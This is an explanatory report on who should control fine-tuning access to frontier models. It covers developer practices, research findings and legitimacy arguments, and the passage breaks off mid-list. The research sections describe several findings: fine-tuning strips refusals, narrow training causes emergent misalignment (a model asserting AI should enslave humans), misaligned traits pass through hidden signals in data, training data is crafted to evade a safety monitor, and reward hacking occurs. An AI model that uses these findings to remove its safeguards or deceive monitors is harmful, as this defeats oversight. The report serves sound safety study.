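# Who should decide who may fine-tune frontier AI models: developers, regulators or standards bodies

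## Fine-tuning access and who controls it now

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on new examples or rewards, which changes how it behaves or what it can do. A health-care company might fine-tune a general model to assign medical billing codes, and a legal software firm might train one to extract citations from documents. The result is a customized model. The company that built the original model is the developer, and the party that fine-tunes it is the customer.

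Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now decide privately which customers may fine-tune them. They choose the models, set the conditions and close the service when they wish. Several proposals would move some or all of this decision to a government regulator, a licensing authority or a standards body, which writes common technical or procedural rules. Supporters expect this to bring more legitimacy and accountability. Critics expect slower decisions, political favouritism and rules that increasingly serve the industry's interests. At the end of 2026, however, hardly any customer can fine-tune the strongest models that companies keep on their own computers, and most of the visible controls concern who may use a model, not who may retrain it.

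### Prompting, example answers and rewards

A language model generates text using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. A user who prompts the model gives it instructions, and perhaps documents or a few sample answers, but doesn't change its parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters, so the new behaviour persists across conversations without a user having to request it each time.

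Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler method, trains a model on example answers. The customer prepares a file of sample conversations. *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock* (Hershey, 2024) describes the format for one of Anthropic's models, in which each line holds a conversation's messages and an optional standing instruction. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to answer as the samples do. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer only has to choose a base model, upload a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500) and start the job.

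Reward-based fine-tuning, which the companies call reinforcement fine-tuning, gives the model no fixed answer to copy. The customer supplies a grader, a program that scores each response. For every question in the data set the system samples several responses, scores them and changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and then it repeats the cycle. The worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, is a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each response contains a label (yes, no or needs review) and a written explanation, and the reward is

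R = 0.5 × L + 0.5 × E

where L is 1 if the label matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and E is a score from 0 to 1 that a second model gives the explanation. A response with the right label and a half-good explanation earns 0.75. One with the wrong label can never earn more than 0.5.

Reinforcement fine-tuning works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task, because otherwise there is no good response to reinforce. If qualified experts disagree about the right answer, the grader also has no reliable standard to score against. The model can also learn to exploit the grader and get high scores without being correct, which researchers call reward hacking. The method can produce real gains on narrow tasks with checkable answers. VentureBeat reported that Harvey, a legal AI company, improved its scores for extracting citations by 20%, and that SafetyKit raised its accuracy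 measure for content moderation from 86% to 90%. OpenAI chose which early customers to present, so these figures are a poor guide to what a typical customer would get.

A file of example answers shows whoever approves a fine-tuning job what behaviour the customer wants. But a file for reward-based training may contain little more than questions, in which case the behaviour depends on the grader.

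### Why a hosted model needs permission and an open-weight model does not

Whoever physically controls a hosted model decides who may fine-tune it. The model stays on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and customers use it over the internet. Because customers never hold the parameters, they cannot change them themselves. They send their data to the host, which runs the training, keeps the customized model, and can refuse at any step.

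OpenAI uses an automated system to screen the training file before a fine-tuning job begins. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, OpenAI also tests the customized model after training in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The company sets the pass thresholds itself and does not give their values in its guide. Biological weapons and hacking have no category of their own, although "illicit" could cover both.

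Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own or rented hardware without approval, and no host screens the data or tests the result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies in November 2025. It found that Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their frontier models, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba protected theirs. All of those five except Anthropic had released the weights of weaker models. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the released weights.

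Cloud companies also make open-weight models easier to fine-tune. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) that customers could fine-tune a dozen more open-weight models without managing any machines, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several from Alibaba's Qwen family. A customer whom AWS turned away could download the same models and train them elsewhere. Whoever decides who may fine-tune hosted models can therefore keep a determined applicant from a capability only to the extent that open-weight models lack it.

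### How OpenAI opened and closed fine-tuning

OpenAI ran a broad fine-tuning service and then decided to end it, the best-documented case of a developer using its control over access. Before that decision, customers could run supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions by themselves. Access to reward-based fine-tuning was narrower. OpenAI tested it with an alpha group from December 2024 and, according to its *Fine-tuning updates*, opened it to "verified organizations" in 2025 for a single reasoning model, o4-mini. Qualifying seems to have been easy. A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, titled *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, said accounts might need a certain usage tier, but that spending $1,000 was enough to reach tier 5.

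In its Custom Models programme, OpenAI gave selected organizations a dedicated group of its researchers to train a custom version of GPT-4. The researchers could modify every step of the training process, and the customer got exclusive access to the resulting model. OpenAI aimed the programme at holders of very large private data sets, with a minimum of billions of tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) announced an expansion. In May 2026, OpenAI added a notice to that announcement about the end of the fine-tuning platform. The notice does not mention the Custom Models programme, so it is unclear whether that is ending too.

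The wind-down of the self-serve platform has three dates, which OpenAI lists in its schedule of retirements:

- On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one.
- On 2 July 2026 it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from everyone else.

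Customized models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with the models customized from them, shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. Reward-based fine-tuning was due to end even earlier, since the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October. OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October, three months ahead. Its published minimum notice is six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, so these customers got the shorter period. One participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, had expected six months.

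OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to customers in which OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted explanation does not mention safety. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for steering models without retraining them, so the article's sympathy for this reasoning should carry somewhat less weight. Customers on the forum suspected that OpenAI was short of computing power or wanted to save money. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI, said that a few specialist firms train models more than ever while everyone else has moved to prompts and surrounding software. Google,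 Microsoft and Amazon all added fine-tuning services between December 2025 and November 2026, which fits Voss's account better than a general loss of demand.

The wind-down also shows that eligibility criteria, the written or unwritten conditions an applicant must meet, can have little to do with danger or merit. OpenAI sorted customers by their history with the product. A hospital that first applied in June 2026 could not start a fine-tuning job, whatever its purpose, while an active customer could continue, subject to the usual automated checks.

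### What other companies offer for their strongest models

Google offers the most recent fine-tunable models among the big US developers, but customers apparently can't fine-tune its best ones. In September 2026, it began a preview of reward-based fine-tuning for Gemini models in its cloud console, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. On 20 November, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. That month it also released three models of the more advanced Gemini 4 family, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, but its detailed lists of what customers can do with them don't include fine-tuning.

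Google has not declared a refusal, and the omission may only be a delay, since Gemini 3.8 Flash went on general sale eleven weeks before its fine-tuning did. For now, however, the gap between the models Google sells and those it lets customers fine-tune has grown. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model.

Anthropic gives the least access to fine-tuning. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the list for Amazon's model-hosting service, includes only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Anthropic also sets conditions on how customers use its recent models. It has designated Claude Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model". AWS (2026) explained at the September launch that this designation brings additional policies on data retention, safety review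 and access wherever a cloud company offers the model.

The models Amazon lists for fine-tuning include several of its own, such as Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite, and Meta's open-weight Llama models. Its reward-based fine-tuning service, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), initially supported only Nova 2 Lite.

Microsoft is the most instructive case of who decides, because it sells access to models that OpenAI built. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 as open to reward-based training by invitation only and directs interested customers to their Microsoft account team. Microsoft introduced this service in May 2026, the month OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning platform, where reward-based training had never extended beyond o4-mini. Earlier that year, Microsoft had extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing customers and told them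 that from April it would be the only provider. A customer can therefore be allowed to fine-tune a base model at one company but not at another. Even invited customers cannot use Microsoft's service to train a model at the frontier of late 2026, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and OpenAI retires it from its own service on 11 December 2026.

### Vetted use of a model that the customer cannot change

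Under vetted access, a company gives access only to customers who have passed a check of identity, purpose or security. The best-known examples in 2026 are OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which let approved users work with models that have strong cybersecurity skills for defensive purposes. In both programmes, the developer decides who gets access, and users work with the model as the developer made it rather than fine-tuning it.

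Google and Anthropic run similar schemes through Google's cloud. Google sells special versions of its Gemini 4 models, with "cyber-permissive" in their technical names, for defensive work that it has approved under its Fairwind Program. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified organizations use several Claude models without the default restrictions on dual-use security tasks, which can help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's retirement schedule lists "the most capable cyber model available to you" as the recommended replacement for gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, which shuts down in February 2027. That wording implies that different OpenAI customers may have access to different models.

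These schemes give customers a model that refuses less, which they might otherwise seek through fine-tuning. When Google releases a more permissive version, it knows what it has changed and can test one model for all approved users. But in fine-tuning the customer chooses the change, and each job produces another model to test. Experience with vetted use can therefore teach a good deal about identity checks, waiting times and refusals, but little about how to judge a training file or a customized model.

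### The three parts of the decision

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) classifies access by which aspects of a model a developer shares (its outputs, weights or training data), how others can use them (sampling answers, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying) and which groups get access. This report is about fine-tuning and which groups may do it. The authority to decide that has three parts.

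Setting the eligibility criteria means specifying which models customers may fine-tune, who may apply, which purposes are acceptable, and what security applicants must have. Deciding each application means judging whether a particular customer and job meet those criteria. Reviewing or revoking decisions means hearing complaints from rejected applicants, checking what approved customers do with their customized models, and withdrawing permission where necessary.

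In OpenAI's self-serve service, one company set the criteria for access, applied them to each customer and handled any appeals, but these jobs can be divided. With driving licences, a legislature sets the minimum age and the content of the test, an examiner passes or fails the candidate, and a court can take the licence away. For fine-tuning, a standards body could write the criteria, the developer or a cloud company could apply them to each customer, and a regulator could hear appeals. Alternatively, a government could set the criteria by law and leave individual decisions to an independent assessor.

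Developers already share some responsibility for the use of their models with other organizations. Anthropic sets the policies for its Covered Models, including on AWS, where another company deals with the customer. Since June 2026, the US government has helped approve which organizations may use certain new models before the public can. Neither arrangement covers fine-tuning, but both show that a developer need not make every decision about its model.

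Setting criteria, making individual decisions and reviewing them call for different strengths. Criteria affect everyone at once, including people who never apply. Kembery and colleagues point out, for example, that limits on fine-tuning could fall hardest on speakers of languages that models handle poorly, because fine-tuning is one way to improve that performance. Individual decisions need speed and technical knowledge of the fine-tuning job. Review needs some independence from whoever made the first decision, and current practice offers less for review than for the other two parts. OpenAI tells a customer which safety categories a model failed and suggests further training, but its guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

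Kembery and colleagues recommend that developers publish their criteria for extending, withdrawing and withholding access, and that governments later consider making good practice a legal requirement. They also concede that there is little evidence on the risks and benefits of different styles of access, which would hamper a regulator as much as a company.

Whether permission to use a customized model can be revoked in practice depends on where the model is. Its host can switch it off at any time. But once a developer has published the weights, as Kembery and colleagues stress, nobody can recall them, and even a regulator with full legal power to revoke permission could not switch the model off.

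## What fine-tuning experiments show a decision-maker would need to know

Whoever decides on a fine-tuning request has to predict how the model will behave after training. Researchers have tested how hard this is by fine-tuning models, mostly open-weight models and older hosted ones, and measuring the results. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, which was still the largest frontier model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service at the time. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to repeat this work on the strongest hosted models of late 2026.

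### Ordinary training data can weaken refusals

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a customer's fine-tuning may undo this training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' own policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The share of answers scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Deliberately harmful training weakened refusals far more, with very little data, and OpenAI's checks at the time did not catch it.

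Both models are long out of date, but medical fine-tuning has produced similar losses in newer ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *SafeTune* (2026) notes that harmless training data has weakened refusals across several families of open-weight models, and that a single benchmark is an unreliable measure of a model's overall safety. A hospital that checked only whether its model had improved at medicine could miss such a loss.

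The effect varies widely in size and sometimes in direction. Across five model families, *SafeGene* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 32.21% to 39.91%, a much smaller change than in the 2023 experiment. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its original model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

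An approval of the original model therefore can't cover its customized versions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that safety documents should apply only to one specific release, and that anyone who fine-tunes it should carry out new evaluations. The evidence suggests that tests of the original don't reveal which customized models are dangerous, though it doesn't suggest that most of them are.

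A mandatory safeguard would probably reduce the average risk, but somebody would still have to test each fine-tuned model instead of approving the training method once. *SafeGene*'s reusable add-on lowered the success rate of harmful requests to 28.44%, below that of the original models, without reducing accuracy. But when Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell only to around 20%, well above the original 5.5%. *DataRx* (2026), which covered three models and seven ordinary tasks, found that safety data helped in some combinations of model and task and made little difference or did harm in others.

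*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety test results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A customized model close to a pass mark could therefore pass or fail by luck, so a fair decision would need repeated tests under a common procedure, which a standards body could write. Testing many customized models would also be expensive, and *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) warned that a dedicated testing organization might not keep up with them, although that depends on how capable a model must be before it needs a test.

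### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in areas the training data never covered. When training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it misbehave more generally, researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave a misaligned answer, but the fine-tuned one did 20% of the time, for example by giving violent advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. For GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%.

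When the user in the training data explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching, training on the same code did not produce similar misbehaviour. So two training files with identical answers can produce very different models. The models that did become misaligned usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could pass a safety test made up of such requests.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. They also point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original researchers picked for interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. These results are less reassuring for frontier models, because the two affected models were the biggest members of the largest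 families, with over 200 billion parameters each, and susceptibility rose with size (a correlation of 0.67).

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a single 32-billion-parameter model that early stopping was unlikely to work. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models and much larger ones, so their result deserves more weight, but it rests on only two runs per model. If they are right, a decision-maker needs to know how long and how intensively the customer will train, as well as what is in the training file.

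A single misalignment score is also of limited use to a decision-maker. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. A licence condition that capped only the overall rate of misaligned answers would not distinguish between these behaviours. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

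### How dangerous a model becomes when trained for harm

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests can do only as much harm as its abilities allow, so a decision-maker also needs to know how much ability fine-tuning can add. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

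Refusals fell to nearly zero. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model now answered questions it had refused and partly because it had become more skilled. Cybersecurity scores barely moved, which the researchers attributed largely to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, that security training did not fix. Overall, the model performed below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level either.

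Fine-tuning removed the safeguards much more easily than it added dangerous skills. But the training data were fairly small and the tools simple, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. Open-weight models have also become more capable since the 2025 tests, in which neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. In July 2026 the British and US government AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. The simulations differ from those used in 2025 and the institutes did not fine-tune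 Kimi K3, so the results don't measure what fine-tuning adds. But they do mean that someone who removes the refusals from a current open-weight model gets one far more capable of cyberattacks than they would have in 2025.

OpenAI designed, ran and reviewed the gpt-oss test, and used it to decide whether to release its own product. It was also well placed to run the test because it had its own training methods, internal biology data and access to the model before release. An outside body would have struggled to repeat the test without OpenAI's help. With that help, SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, ran four further biology tests on the fine-tuned model.

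### How much the training file reveals

Anyone deciding before training begins would naturally start with the customer's data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems can predict misbehaviour from that data. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The AI systems had to predict whether fine-tuning a particular model on a given dataset would significantly increase a specific failure.

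On a test set in which half the cases went wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance. A purpose-built forecaster reached 69.7% by combining an AI auditor's reading of the file with how often each failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the original model was to it. So the file contains useful evidence, but even the best method was wrong in about three cases out of ten. The researchers had written many of the harmful examples to get past a safety monitor, which makes their test harder than judging an ordinary customer's file.

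In some cases, a person inspecting the training data may find nothing wrong with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. The effect appeared only when both models had the same or a closely matched base. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, so it may be less general than Cloud and colleagues suggest. Cloud and colleagues' advice to check where data and models come from, as well as how models behave, seems sensible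 either way.

Checking the training data is therefore not enough, which strengthens the case for checking the applicant too. A company can learn things from an applicant that the training data alone can't show, such as who the customer is, what the model is for and which model wrote the data. But applicant checks mainly help against malicious customers. A hospital whose assistant stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning would pass any identity check, and only a test of the customized model would reveal the problem. None of these experiments measured whether vetting would have turned attackers away.

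### Who holds the evidence

A regulator or independent assessor would have to rely on whatever evidence it could get. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, offer the best measure of how much each kind of access helps an auditor detect malicious fine-tuning. They gave an AI auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five legitimate ones, and ran 20 audits of each with different sets of tools. The table gives the share of audits of malicious models that the auditor flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of legitimate models.

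| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and customized models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training file and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the file | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
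| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An outside body that could only question the models would miss almost everything, but one that also had the file could work out what to look for and test for it. The results at a 1% false-alarm rate are shaky because, with five legitimate models and 20 audits of each, that rate amounts to a single audit. This probably explains why one of the best-equipped auditors caught only 4.2%. The results at a 5% false-alarm rate are steadier and support the same broad conclusion. Newer models may also be better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4.

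When a model is hosted, the host has most of this evidence. The host is often the developer, but when Microsoft fine-tunes an OpenAI model for a customer, the training file goes to Microsoft. The host also knows the training settings and can save copies of the model during training. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't test early stopping on GPT-4o because they couldn't get such copies. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* studied only open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

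An outside decision-maker must therefore either obtain the file, the models and the training records or rely on the host's account of them. Access to the file alone would already help a good deal, and Chen and colleagues suggest using their forecaster for third-party audits, since it works before the customized model exists. But Qi and colleagues note that even a developer's inspection of customer data raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property. Passing patient records or legal files to another body would add to those concerns. Both Egler's and Chen's teams studied only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well an auditor could judge the grader in a reward-based job.

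### Real applicants and real decision-makers

Researchers create the malicious customers in these experiments, so the results don't reveal how many real ones there are. In Egler and colleagues' sample, eight of the thirteen models were malicious by design. The true proportion matters a great deal for whether a check is workable. If p is the share of malicious requests, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged requests that really are malicious is

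d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

In the best result at 1% false alarms, d is 0.562 and f is 0.01. If one request in a hundred is malicious, about 36% of flagged requests are malicious. If one in a thousand is malicious, the figure drops to about 5%, and an authority that refused every flagged request would turn away around 18 legitimate customers for each attacker it stopped. At these rates, a flag could justify a closer look but hardly a refusal, and rejected customers would need a way to appeal.

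The experiments also don't show whether a regulator would judge requests better than a company does, because none of them gave the same requests to both. A company has the evidence but also a commercial interest in the answer, while a regulator might be more independent but know less. Someone could test this by giving company reviewers and public officials the same training files, whose outcomes researchers have already measured, and comparing the two groups' mistakes.

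## Arguments from legitimacy and accountability

Even if a company judged every fine-tuning request correctly, people could still ask what gives it the right to judge. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, illustrates this with social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organize but faced a crisis of trust because the public disputed their right to set the rules. Political theorists discuss such disputes in terms of legitimacy and accountability, terms they use more narrowly than most people do.

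### A right to decide and a duty to answer

A decision-maker is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a justified right to decide, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006, *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*). Normative legitimacy gives people a reason to comply even with decisions they think are mistaken. If a legitimate authority refused a hospital permission to fine-tune a model, the hospital could appeal, but it would have a moral reason not to get round the refusal by misdescribing its project.

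Abiri uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, which is about whether people accept an authority, and people can accept one that doesn't deserve it. Abiri cites survey research from China in which giving policies the form of law, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents see them as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. A permission system for fine-tuning could likewise win acceptance it doesn't deserve, so the normative sense, which is about whether an authority deserves acceptance, is the better guide to who should decide.

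Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. It must not persist in serious injustice, it should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and it should follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. The more fully it meets these criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. They had in mind bodies like the World Trade Organization, which have no worldwide electorate. A national regulator can have the backing of an elected legislature, so it is reasonable to expect more of one.

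*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from fines to bad publicity. Publishing information does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to scrutinize it, and neither does consulting the public beforehand, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done.

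A developer that published its eligibility criteria would be transparent but not yet accountable. It would be accountable only if a rejected applicant, or someone harmed by an approved customer, could challenge the decision before a body with the power to question the company and impose a consequence.

### The case for taking the decision from developers

The argument for moving the decision has four premises:

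1. Permission to fine-tune distributes a capability that is both valuable and dangerous.
2. The decision affects people who are not customers.
3. The company that decides answers mainly to its owners.
4. Anyone with this kind of power over others should use it under rules that those others could accept, and should answer to a body that acts for them.

If all four hold, developers should not have the decision to themselves.

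Some of the support for the first premise comes from Howard (2023), an opponent of licensing. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* lists fine-tuning among the features of full access that let insiders build new models faster and better than people limited to a restricted service. The danger is that fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals. But the premise is weaker where an open-weight model can match the hosted one.

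The second premise is hard to dispute. The patients of a hospital that uses a customized model have no contract with the developer, and neither do the targets of a cyberattack. Unlike dissatisfied customers, they can't switch to another supplier. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, domination is having an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, and the test is whether those people can effectively challenge its use.

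The clearest recent example for the third premise concerns the use of a model rather than fine-tuning. In spring 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary on the American law and security site Just Security, objected that the public was relying on a company's goodwill, since no government could have stopped a wider release.

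The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the least secure. Carmakers and chemical suppliers also affect strangers and answer to shareholders, yet governments mostly limit what they may sell and to whom, without approving each buyer. So the argument shows that developers need an outside check, but not that a regulator should handle every application to fine-tune a model.

Abiri argues that fair procedures inside a company can make its decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company's power to make them. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The Board can improve how Meta moderates speech without giving Meta any authority from the people it governs. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) likewise distinguishes transparency from legitimacy and holds that authority over AI belongs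 in public institutions. If this is right, the public has a claim to write the rules, though a company could still apply them.

### The case for developer discretion

Developers usually know their models best. Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the companies building the most capable models often know more than their customers about how to test them, how their abilities grow and what the early signs of catastrophic risk look like. The company hosting a fine-tuning job also has most of the evidence about it.

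A host can also stop a training job or switch off a customized model within hours of seeing a problem. An agency that had to notify the customer and hold a hearing first would take longer.

These advantages bear on legitimacy as well as convenience. Under Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, a developer that stopped more harm and approved more good uses than any feasible alternative would have a stronger right to decide. The Mythos case offers some support, since Anthropic held back a valuable product and committed $100 million to helping operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. Even Just Security's commentary calls the company's choices apparently reasonable, but it raises the concern that the next company might choose differently, which one good decision by Anthropic can't rule out.

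Developers also have a reason to be careful, because a company whose customized model helped a criminal could face lawsuits and lose customers. But this incentive can make a company too cautious, since it may lose a lot from a bad approval and very little from a wrongful refusal, which harms the applicant and the people the applicant would have helped. For a large enough disaster, the incentive is too weak, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

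Businesses are ordinarily free to choose their customers, within limits such as discrimination and competition law. This is a serious argument against a duty to serve, under which a developer would have to fine-tune its model for anyone who met a public standard. It is a weaker argument against a minimum standard that only bars developers from serving certain customers, since they could still turn away anyone else. The freedom to choose also protects applicants only if they can go elsewhere. One company's refusal would matter little if several developers offered to fine-tune comparable models, but at the end of 2026 hardly any offer it for their strongest models.

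### Whether the provider or the deployer should have the last word

Wang's paper is part of a 2026 debate that adds another candidate, the deployer, which is the organization that puts a model to use. One side favours governance centred on the provider, the company that supplies the model. Wang associates this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic's own capability thresholds, risk reports and executive reviews largely govern what it releases. Amodei only partly fits this view, because he also wants outside audits that could stop an unsafe release, which would limit the provider's power.

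Wang objects that providers can end up with "authority without consequence". A provider may be the best judge of a model's general dangers, but it doesn't know a particular hospital's legal duties, contracts or approval procedures, and it doesn't bear the full consequences when something goes wrong there. Wang would therefore let the deployer decide whether an AI system may take a high-impact action in its own organization, such as changing a live computer system or sending out regulated information. Wang accepts strong provider control over access to the most dangerous capabilities. In Wang's reading, guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada also spreads responsibility and doesn't give providers sole authority.

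Wang was not writing about fine-tuning, and the argument only partly applies to it. It supports letting deployers decide how to use a customized model, but gives little support for letting them decide whether one may be created. A clinic is well placed to decide whether its customized model may draft discharge letters, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how far training may weaken the model's safeguards, because the harm could reach people with no connection to the clinic. Malicious customers are deployers too, so giving deployers the final say on fine-tuning would remove the check where it is most needed.

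### When public control adds accountability

Giving the decision to a public body doesn't make it accountable automatically. A useful test comes from health care, where Norman Daniels and James Sabin asked when a decision to limit treatment is fair. According to *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital*, which applies the test to one hospital's choice, they developed it for managed care in the United States, where private insurers often make such decisions. It has four conditions:

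- Relevance: the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant.
- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to the public.
- Appeals: people can challenge the decision, and the institution can revise it.
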